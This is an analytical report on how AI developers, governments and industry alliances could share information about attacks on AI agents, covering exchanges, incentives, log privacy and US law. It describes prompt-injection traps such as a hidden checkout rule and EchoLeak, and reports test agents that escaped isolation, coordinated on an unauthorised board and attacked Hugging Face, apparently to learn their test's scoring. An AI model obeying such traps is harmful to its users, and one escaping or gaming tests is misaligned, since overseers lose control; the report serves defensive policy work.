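A quota like the CTA's would also need different scoring. If each new observable earned 5 points, a member could meet the quota by having a language model reword one trap 2,000 times. Points for a new technique, or for repeating another member's test, would be harder to earn by rewording.

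#### Private data

Malware samples usually contain no personal information, so VirusTotal can share them widely, but ordinary documents can be confidential. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that people have uploaded restricted documents, apparently without realising that VirusTotal's premium customers could read them. For files that a customer can't share, VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* offers a separate service that keeps the results within the customer's organisation and usually deletes the file after 24 hours.

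Agent logs routinely contain private data. A log of the kettle purchase might include the user's home address and payment details, and a log of an email attack might include much of the user's inbox. Even with names removed, the surrounding messages may still identify someone.

A safer approach is to replay the trap with invented data and share those results instead of the log. This won't work for every attack, since some traps may succeed only because of something in the user's own files, and the developer may have to withhold those details.

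### What to keep and what to redesign

None of the four models suits everything that developers could share about attacks on agents. An open pool like VirusTotal's suits malicious skills and public web pages, which anyone could have found. Agent logs should not be shared this way, since VirusTotal passes submissions on to other companies. MISP's model suits logs better because a developer can keep the full log on its own server and share only the parts that other members need.

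An ISAC works well for sharing techniques and near misses, because people have to explain and discuss them. Automated feeds like the CTA's work well for sharing page addresses, but each address needs an expiry date and should identify the exact page. If a visitor plants a trap in one review on a large shopping site, blocking the whole site would repeat the mistake of the feeds that listed GitHub.

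The hash, the one-off scan and the volume-based quota all need to change. Repeated tests take time, so an exchange should share a malicious page's address immediately and add the test results later. A developer can then block the page within minutes, even if making its agent resist the technique takes weeks.

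## Exchanges built or proposed for AI agents

By December 2026, the largest model developers had agreed to share information about threats to AI with each other, and the US government accepted voluntary reports. A much larger industry alliance had drafted rules for an exchange specifically about agents, but there was no public sign that the exchange had started taking reports. A developer outside the largest companies could therefore still miss a warning about an attack that works on its own agent.

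### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest membership. In 2025 its member companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about risks from their most advanced models. The Forum described the scheme at a workshop on 14 May 2026, in slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It covers three categories of information:

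- Vulnerabilities and weaknesses are flaws that an attacker could exploit in a model. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share methods of attack and indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

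A single trap can produce information in the first two categories. If Google found the kettle trap, its model's tendency to accept a false checkout rule would be a vulnerability, and the page's address would be a threat indicator. The Forum defines both categories in terms of models, but much of the danger to an agent comes from its tools and permissions. EchoLeak depended on a faulty link filter and a Teams service, neither of which is part of a model. The definitions don't clearly include such flaws, though members may well discuss them.

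The Forum also distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. It defines information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions that helps everyone learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after something has gone wrong, usually from a company and within a fixed time. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

It rightly warned the workshop against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. Suppose an engineer at one developer wants to tell another about a trap that nearly made an agent leak a user's email. If the message might count as legal notice of an incident, a lawyer will want to read it first, and the message could arrive days late.

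The Forum also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This concern is less convincing for traps, because a developer can send a brief first report and correct it later.

Outsiders have little way to judge how well the agreement works. The Forum's slides don't include how many reports members exchange or how many repairs follow. Nonmember developers must rely on a member choosing to warn them.

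### CISA's playbook and the two AI-ISACs

CISA accepts reports from a much wider range of organisations. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook sets out a procedure but didn't create a new organisation. A developer or deployer voluntarily tells CISA what it knows about an attack or flaw, and CISA can check the report, warn affected organisations and pass the information to its partners.

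Sharing through CISA has some advantages over an agreement between competitors. CISA doesn't sell agents, and it already coordinates the disclosure of ordinary software flaws, so someone who found an attack like EchoLeak could report every part of it to CISA. But CISA depends on what companies volunteer, and its checklist doesn't include how often an attack worked.

CISA's position within the government has also become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency was missing from a new White House group on AI. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share threat data, was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

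An ISAC for AI could do this work on a more permanent basis. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to establish an AI-ISAC. It would share information about threats to AI among critical infrastructure organisations, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. These organisations mostly deploy agents rather than develop them, so the centre could reach many businesses that the Frontier Model Forum doesn't. In February 2026, the plan was still under discussion.

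A private body called AI-ISAC launched in October 2025. It is separate from the planned federal centre, so a company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should check which one sent the invitation.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the related problem of duplicated work on software flaws. AI models have become good at finding these flaws, and several organisations may waste effort searching for or repairing the same ones. Gold Eagle lets AI companies, cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators coordinate that work, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

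Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary. Government and industry engineers check that reported flaws are real, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help repair them. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure.

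Gold Eagle wouldn't suit most traps. The kettle page contains no software flaw to repair, and its false checkout rule would work just as well on another shop's site. A fault like the one in Copilot's link filter might qualify if an AI model found it. An exchange for traps would also need to check reports and remove duplicates. Gold Eagle could provide early evidence of how well competitors and agencies can do this together.

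That evidence may be hard to obtain because the White House declined to name the participating companies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said only that they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

The White House task force is working on broader national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on the standards at its meeting on 12 November 2026, CNA reported. Members also discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. If the standards treat a hijacked agent as a safety incident, developers may have to report some traps they can now keep private.

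### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed proposal for an exchange followed an attack by AI agents. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

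The incident shows why companies may need to combine their evidence. Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion in its systems, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. Nobody had planted a trap for these agents, but the evidence would be split in much the same way if a trap made one company's agent break into another's systems.

The law did little to ensure that anyone investigated the incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that California officials didn't consider it serious enough to require reporting under state law. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the investigations that did take place were voluntary and limited, although they produced concrete lessons.

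CNA reported that OpenAI and other AI companies later disclosed more cases of agents breaking out of their test environments, often weeks or months after they happened. In some cases, the companies did so only after independent researchers had discovered the breakout.

### What SAFE would ask of its members

The chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance a week after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) dates the launch to 27 July. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs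 the alliance.

Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. They would also have to report certain near misses.

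These duties would apply whatever the agent or its operator intended. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation "may explain an incident", but the operator would still have to report it. This closes a loophole for incidents that begin as tests, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

Members would also preserve the evidence: the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder. He told Axios that SAFE was based on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. But that system collects voluntary written accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, while accident investigators outside NASA read flight recorders. SAFE would therefore ask much more of its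 members than NASA asks of pilots.

#### Which traps it would cover

SAFE would cover some traps but not others. An attack like EchoLeak would be reportable if it exposed a customer's emails. The kettle trap probably wouldn't be, because adding a warranty to an order doesn't breach confidential information or involve entering a system without permission. But the user still loses money, and the same page could mislead other developers' agents. Adding a fourth kind of reportable event, in which outside content makes an agent act against its user's request, would cover such cases.

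The definition of a near miss will matter even more. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probed a boundary and failed. Yet agents that read the open web must regularly encounter and ignore planted instructions, many of them jokes, and reports of every one would overwhelm SAFE's analysts. SAFE could require a report only if the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal before something stopped it. The five runs in which the spending limit blocked payment for the kettle warranty would meet that test.

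SAFE or the reporting member would also have to rerun each attack to measure how often it works, which can't be done from the log of a single event.

#### The deadlines

Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The table shows when these deadlines would fall for the attack on Hugging Face if they ran from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and if there was a data exposure to report.

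| Step | Deadline | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 24 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 19 August |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, a week after the 30-day date. That wouldn't necessarily have broken the draft rules, which allow for security, legal and investigative constraints, and a shorter statement could have served as the preliminary report. The confidential report would probably have been more useful to other developers, who could have started checking by the end of July whether agents in their own tests had a way to communicate with each other.

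Four business days is a reasonable time for a first account of an incident, but it is slow for sharing the address of a malicious page. A developer that found such a page on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday to report it. The draft might work better with a separate, much shorter deadline for indicators that other members can block immediately.

Deadlines also don't help until somebody notices the incident. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its agents. A trap that subtly biases an agent's choices could go unnoticed for much longer.

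#### Governance and outputs

The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as neutral. Its governing body would represent different parts of the industry, and no single vendor would control its findings. The same procedures would apply to open and proprietary systems. Axios reported that government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Neutrality may be difficult to achieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reported in December that Nvidia was expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Two of the five companies named as drafters would then have the same owner. The Linux Foundation became the alliance's steward in September, which should help, but members will also want to know who chooses the analysts and who may see the raw evidence.

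SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls to prevent them. The exchange could also publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, example configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. These could help developers that have never had a serious incident to report.

The SAFE draft combines information sharing and incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum keeps apart. As in information sharing, its purpose is shared learning and its reports would start out confidential. But it also has a list of reportable events, fixed deadlines and a public report, which resemble incident reporting. Companies may be uncomfortable with this combination, especially as SAFE has no formal safe harbour for members that disclose damaging details. It would, however, give outsiders a public record of at least some incidents, which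 the Forum's agreement does not.

### Who has joined the alliance

The alliance had quickly grown to more than 120 member organisations by the time it published the draft, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Members include Microsoft, Adobe, Dell and the French model developer Mistral. The software company GitLab joined in October, as it announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).

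Tech.eu reported that SAFE's website did not list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI in October 2026. Those companies' models run a large share of the agents in use, so SAFE would have much less evidence without them. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened again, SAFE would also have no report from OpenAI.

At a conference in Prague, a questioner suggested to Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, that the alliance might be only symbolic and that its members wouldn't really share information with rivals. Weatherford conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest. He said the alliance's success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there were.

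The number of members is weak evidence on this point. A company risks little by joining an alliance, but it could lose customers by reporting an embarrassing failure. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But he said this in August, when members had only a draft to approve. The number of reports that members submit in SAFE's first year would be much better evidence.

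When asked why OpenAI wasn't a member, Weatherford said that several big companies hadn't signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. The backlog would explain OpenAI's absence only if the company had applied, and he didn't say it had. OpenAI may have no objection to the alliance's aims, though. According to Tech.eu, the alliance grew out of an open letter urging the White House to back open-source AI, and both OpenAI and Google signed it.

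SAFE had made little visible progress by December. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing risks in AI models, which it built with Microsoft and other alliance members. The release shows that members can work together, but sharing tools is easier for them than sharing accounts of their own failures.

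### The labs' planned standards body

Three of the absent companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have been planning their own AI standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that they were working together on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

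*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed authority modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. Nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

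None of these reports mentions sharing data about attacks. A standard for reporting incidents could still help, since developers can more easily compare incidents recorded in the same way. But an authority that receives reports may not pass the details to other companies. The US financial industry has both FINRA, which oversees brokers, and FS-ISAC, which circulates warnings about attacks. Agent developers may also need both kinds of organisation, partly because a company could be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to one that can discipline it.

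The plan may also conflict with competition law. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Most of these bodies are American, but a trap on a public website can reach agents in any country. In October 2026, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reported that participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely.

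Participation would be voluntary, and Wong argued for starting with small groups of countries instead of an elaborate international organisation. That seems wise, because governments that can't agree on how to regulate AI may still agree on what to call an incident. The shared categories would need to distinguish agents that someone has misled from agents that overstep on their own, because the two problems need different defences.

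Wong also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models encounter serious failures and near misses too. Those users get little attention in the schemes described here, apart from CISA's playbook and the SAFE draft.

### Where a warning could get lost

Suppose a business with five employees runs a shopping assistant built on an OpenAI model, and an employee finds the kettle trap in the assistant's logs. The business can't report it to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all large developers. It could report the trap to OpenAI, which might warn the other members. It could also report it to CISA, if the employee knows that CISA accepts such reports.

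Researchers who studied the existing channels for reporting AI flaws found that even experienced colleagues often had trouble finding the right one, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They also found that organisations collect different information and have different rules about what they can share. Reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't speed up a report to another, so the person who found it has to do most of the work of telling other developers.

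SAFE's draft invites deployers to take part, but the duties seem too heavy for a five-person shop, which can't easily preserve full records of an agent's steps, meet a four-day deadline and publish a report within 30 days. An exchange could instead accept a short report from any deployer, with no further duties, and ask the agent's developer for the technical details. A page address, the date and a description of what the agent did would be enough to start an investigation.

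A small deployer, such as a five-person business, is also unlikely to have anyone who can turn a warning about an attack technique into a defence. It is probably best protected if the company that supplies its agent software, such as OpenAI, receives the warning and updates the product. An exchange that recruits the main suppliers could therefore protect many small businesses that never join.

#### Between the Forum and the alliance

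If OpenAI does warn the Forum's other members about the kettle trap, Mistral, which belongs to the alliance, may not hear about it, even though its models could be just as easy to fool. Korgul and colleagues found both closed and open models susceptible to traps.

The division between the two groups only partly matches the one between developers of closed and open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released downloadable models, and Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* lists Amazon among the alliance's newer members. Engineers at Microsoft and Amazon could in principle pass warnings from one group to the other, but a company that shares something in confidence with the Forum will expect other members not to repeat it elsewhere.

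A formal agreement between the groups would be more reliable. It could let either group share a description of a technique after removing the payload and the affected product's name. Mistral would then learn, without being told whose agent had failed, that shopping agents may obey false checkout rules, and could test its own models. Gold Eagle already brings some developers of open-source models together with other AI companies, but it covers only software flaws.

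#### Rules that software can read

None of these bodies is yet known to publish a regular feed of detection rules for traps. The Forum's members can exchange indicators, but only among themselves. SAFE could publish rules if it opens. Open-source projects such as prompt-shield and Raucle run their own feeds.

The alliance's members already have some of the tools they need. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft is releasing PyRIT and RAMPART, which security teams can use to turn what they learn from an incident into automated tests. Amazon has contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a user or program may do. A rule in a language like Cedar could forbid a shopping agent from buying anything the user hasn't approved. This would block the kettle trap however the page was worded. But each developer would first have to connect the rule to its own shopping tools and record what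 the user had approved.

The alliance could try this out without waiting for confidential reports by writing tests and rules for attacks that are already public, such as EchoLeak, and asking ten members to use them. If most of them couldn't get the rules to work with their own agents, SAFE would know to fix the format before asking anyone to report a new incident.

### The bodies compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, or the most recent known before then. It leaves out the private AI-ISAC.

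| Body | Members or participants | What it covers | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies at signing | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | An industry body, for its members | Operating |
| JCDC playbook | Companies and other organisations that choose to report | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | CISA | Available; the law protecting those who share was due to expire in December |
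| Federal AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure sectors | Threats to AI systems | The Department of Homeland Security would lead it | Proposed; still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators, mostly unnamed | Software flaws that AI models find | The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Announced in July 2026 |
| SAFE | Open to developers, deployers, researchers and others; the alliance had over 120 members in August | Incidents and near misses involving agents | A neutral body, under the draft | Draft; no public sign that it takes reports |
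| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; no known plan to share attack data | The companies themselves | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Singapore's pilot | Countries that volunteer | Shared categories and reports of AI incidents | Participating countries | Proposed in October 2026 |

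## Why competitors hold back and what makes them contribute

A developer that reports a trap has to write it up and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. So even a company that would gain from an exchange with many reports may leave the reporting to others. An exchange's entry rules and the law can both make reporting more attractive, but neither removes all the drawbacks for the developer.

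### A game with five developers

Suppose five developers have each found one trap that the others don't know about. A developer who shares a finding loses 2, in staff time and risk, and each of the other four gains 1. The payoffs here are illustrative.

If all five share, each developer gains 4 from the others' findings and loses 2 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that keeps its finding while the other four share gains 4. Withholding leaves a developer 2 better off than sharing, however many of the others share. If each developer considers only its own payoff, nobody shares and everyone gets nothing, a problem economists call free riding.

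An exchange can discourage free riding by sending reports only to contributors, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does with its minimum quota. A developer that withholds then gets 0, while one that contributes still gets 2 if the other four also contribute.

| Other developers that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding if everyone gets the reports | Payoff from withholding if only contributors do |
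|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The rule solves the problem only once the exchange is running. A developer gains from contributing if at least three others do, so a new exchange can fail even though all five want it to succeed. The developers could start with an agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed.

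Competition makes contributing less attractive. A rival that learns about a trap can fix its agent and may then win customers who would have chosen the sharer's product because it was safer. If the sharer loses d for each rival that its report strengthens, contributing to a full exchange pays only when:

4 − 2 − 4d > 0, so d < 0.5

If d is 0.6, for example, a contributor loses 0.4 overall and would do better to stay out.

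Some developers also have more findings than others. Suppose the largest has three and the other four have one each. Sharing all three would cost it 6 and bring in only 4, even if it lost nothing to competitors. It would do better to share only the one finding needed to qualify. The companies whose agents encounter the most traps may therefore have the least to gain from a members-only exchange.

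Excluding non-contributors also leaves their users exposed, even though they had no say in the decision. An exchange could send urgent warnings to everyone and keep its tests and detection rules for contributors. In the five-developer game with no loss to competition, the exchange could give non-contributors almost half the value of each report and contributing would still be the better choice, because a withholder would receive less than 2.

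### Two economic models with different answers

Economists modelled this problem when the first ISACs were new. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) consider two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. If a firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

In the simplest version, the shared work directly replaces some of the other firm's own work. Suppose, with invented figures, that each firm would spend 100 if it worked alone, and that each shares half of what it learns. Each then needs to spend only about 67, because the other's work is worth another 33 to it:

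66.7 + 0.5 × 66.7 ≈ 100

A firm that stops sharing but still receives help can cut its spending to 50, while its partner must return to spending 100. If both withhold, both spend 100. Sharing costs nothing directly in this model, unlike in the five-developer game. A firm withholds because a partner that receives help spends less on its own security, so has less to give back. Gordon and colleagues prove that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing.

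They also show that enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost but doesn't always make the firm more secure, because it may cut its own security spending by more than the help it receives is worth. In one of their numerical examples, the chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. An exchange could therefore save its members money but leave their agents a little easier to attack.

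Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses expected under ideal sharing. A member would then pay more if its silence led to another member's breach. But the exchange would have to verify every loss and know each member's likelihood of suffering one. That isn't realistic for agents, since a developer often can't see the damage inside a deployer's systems.

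The model leaves out the loss d. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a reason to withhold intelligence, but to study less obvious barriers, they assume that firms don't profit this way.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes competition and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two firms that sell similar products and compete on price. When one firm shares, customers become more confident in the other, which can then raise its price. The sharer gains too, because it faces less pressure to keep its own price low. However, news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away, so each firm shares up to the point where this risk outweighs the benefit of weaker price competition. Firms share more when their products are more alike, because a price war would hurt them more.

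| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of competition | None; a rival's breach doesn't change a firm's profits | Firms compete on price and can lose customers to each other |
| Benefit to the receiver | A lower chance of a breach | Cheaper security and more confident customers |
| Direct cost to the sharer | None | Lost sales if news of its breaches leaks |
| Security spending when firms share | Falls or stays the same | Tends to rise |
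| What firms do if left to choose | Share nothing | Share some information, but not all of it |

Both results come from mathematical models, not from observing firms. Agents that do similar jobs are close substitutes, which favours sharing in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. But this result also depends on customers feeling safer because the firms are cooperating. Sharing could instead reduce demand for the receiver's product, for example if news of one hijacked shopping agent scares people away from all of them. In that case, Gal-Or and Ghose find that no firm shares.

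Customers also can't see confidential reports, so a company might gain their trust by joining an exchange and then contribute very little. An exchange could make this harder by publishing how many of each member's reports other members found useful, without describing the reports.

### Publicity, trade secrets and staff time

The cost of 2 in the game combines several costs, and each needs its own remedy.

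The usual remedy for bad publicity is to remove the developer's name from a report, but this works poorly in a small group. If only two of five members sell shopping agents, the one that didn't report the kettle trap can tell that the other did. An exchange can reduce the risk of identification by combining similar cases from several members, though this delays the warning. Members also have to trust the people who receive the original report. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, the US reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties.

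Trade secrets are harder to protect because the details that best help another developer rebuild an attack may also be the most commercially valuable. A system prompt and a list of tools, for example, show how the product works. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company that receives threat information must follow any lawful restrictions the sender has placed on its use, such as a ban on using a system prompt to develop products. But a rival's engineers would still remember any good ideas in it, and the sender would struggle to prove that they had copied them. Developers should normally share the technique and a test on a practice site, and leave the system prompt out unless another member can't reproduce the attack without it.

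Staff time is the easiest cost to reduce. If a shorter form and help from the exchange's own analysts cut the cost of sharing in the game from 2 to 1, contributing would pay as long as d was below 0.75 instead of 0.5:

4 − 1 − 4d > 0, so d < 0.75

Membership fees can pay for the exchange's analysts, but a flat fee would discourage small developers. The exchange could instead charge members by size, as FS-ISAC does, and reduce the fee for those whose reports other members have confirmed.

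### Private data in agent logs

Much of the private data in an agent's log belongs to people other than its user. Before an email assistant encounters an attack, it may have searched through messages from the user's doctor, employer and family, who never accepted the developer's terms.

The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act requires a company to remove information it knows to be personal from a threat indicator before sharing it, unless the information is directly related to the threat. The company can review each indicator or use software designed to remove such information.

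This safeguard is fairly weak for agent logs. It covers only what the company knows to be personal at the time, and software can miss details that identify someone only in combination, such as a midwife's appointment in a village of 400 people. Personal information may also be directly related to the threat. If an attacker makes an email look like a note from the user's sister, the sister's name and writing style may explain why the agent believed it.

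A better approach is to edit the log in stages. The developer can first cut it down to the steps from the agent reading the trap to its last harmful action, and note any earlier memory entry that contributed. Next, the developer can replace private values with descriptions, such as "a payment of under £60 to a new payee". Finally, the developer can replay the attack with invented data to check that the shortened record still shows what went wrong. If the replay fails, the developer probably removed something important, and can look for it in the original log without sending that log to anyone.

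The original log still creates a risk. SAFE's draft asks members to preserve full records of incidents, but the longer a developer stores them, the more time a thief or former employee has to copy them. The developer could encrypt the log, let only a few investigators open it, and set a deletion date, extending it only for a specific reason such as a lawsuit.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Among the risks of sharing, companies most often ask Congress to reduce the risk of lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving this information in line with the Act.

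Companies that share threat intelligence with the government keep privilege and trade-secret protection for what they send, and the material is exempt from public-records laws, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The law limits how regulators can use a shared indicator, but the indicator can still inform new state and local cybersecurity rules.

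The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information about a failure, but not over the failure itself. If the kettle agent's developer tells its competitors about the trap, a customer can't sue it for telling them but can still sue over the unwanted warranty.

#### Whether the Act is in force

In early December 2026, the Act was in force only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it that November until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. In February, Congress renewed it until the end of September and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry date (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Companies that shared during the lapses were therefore covered, but they couldn't have known that when they shared.

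A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last until late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*). It could extend the Act too, as earlier ones did, but Congress hadn't decided.

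A longer renewal has support from both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a section of the House's defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

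The lapses provide some evidence of how much the legal protection matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have little effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. His members already had contracts and working habits, so their behaviour shows little about what a new exchange for agents would need.

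Industry groups wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups were lobbying for the Act's renewal, so they had an incentive to stress the danger of a lapse.

An exchange shouldn't rely on the Act alone. Its members can also sign a contract to keep reports confidential and not to sue each other for sharing them in good faith. The contract would stay in force if the Act lapsed, but it wouldn't bind customers, regulators or anyone else outside the exchange.

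#### Whether a prompt or log counts

The Act's definitions don't mention prompts or agents. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control and the harm from an incident. A vulnerability includes any feature of software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

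The email used in EchoLeak easily fits the definitions, because it got past Microsoft's filters and sent private data out. The kettle trap is less certain, but the developer probably has a better argument than the shop. The definitions also cover unauthorised efforts to harm the integrity of a system or its information, and the page hid an instruction from people in order to change their orders. The shop could argue that its page was public and that the agent used permissions its owner had given it.

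Another part of the definition covers methods of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. An agent acts with its user's access and can be tricked in the same way, but Congress wrote the rule in 2015 with people in mind, so a careful lawyer would prefer to rely on the broader wording about vulnerabilities.

The table applies the definitions to what developers might share. The answers are a reading of the statute's text, and courts could disagree.

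| Material | Does the Act probably cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak email | Yes | It shows a method of defeating a security control |
| The attacker's web address | Yes | It helps to identify the threat |
| A rule that detects the trap | Yes, as a defensive measure | The definition includes signatures and techniques that detect threats |
| The steps of a log in which the agent obeyed the trap | Probably | They describe the weakness and the harm |
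| The user's whole inbox | No | Most of it isn't necessary to describe the threat |
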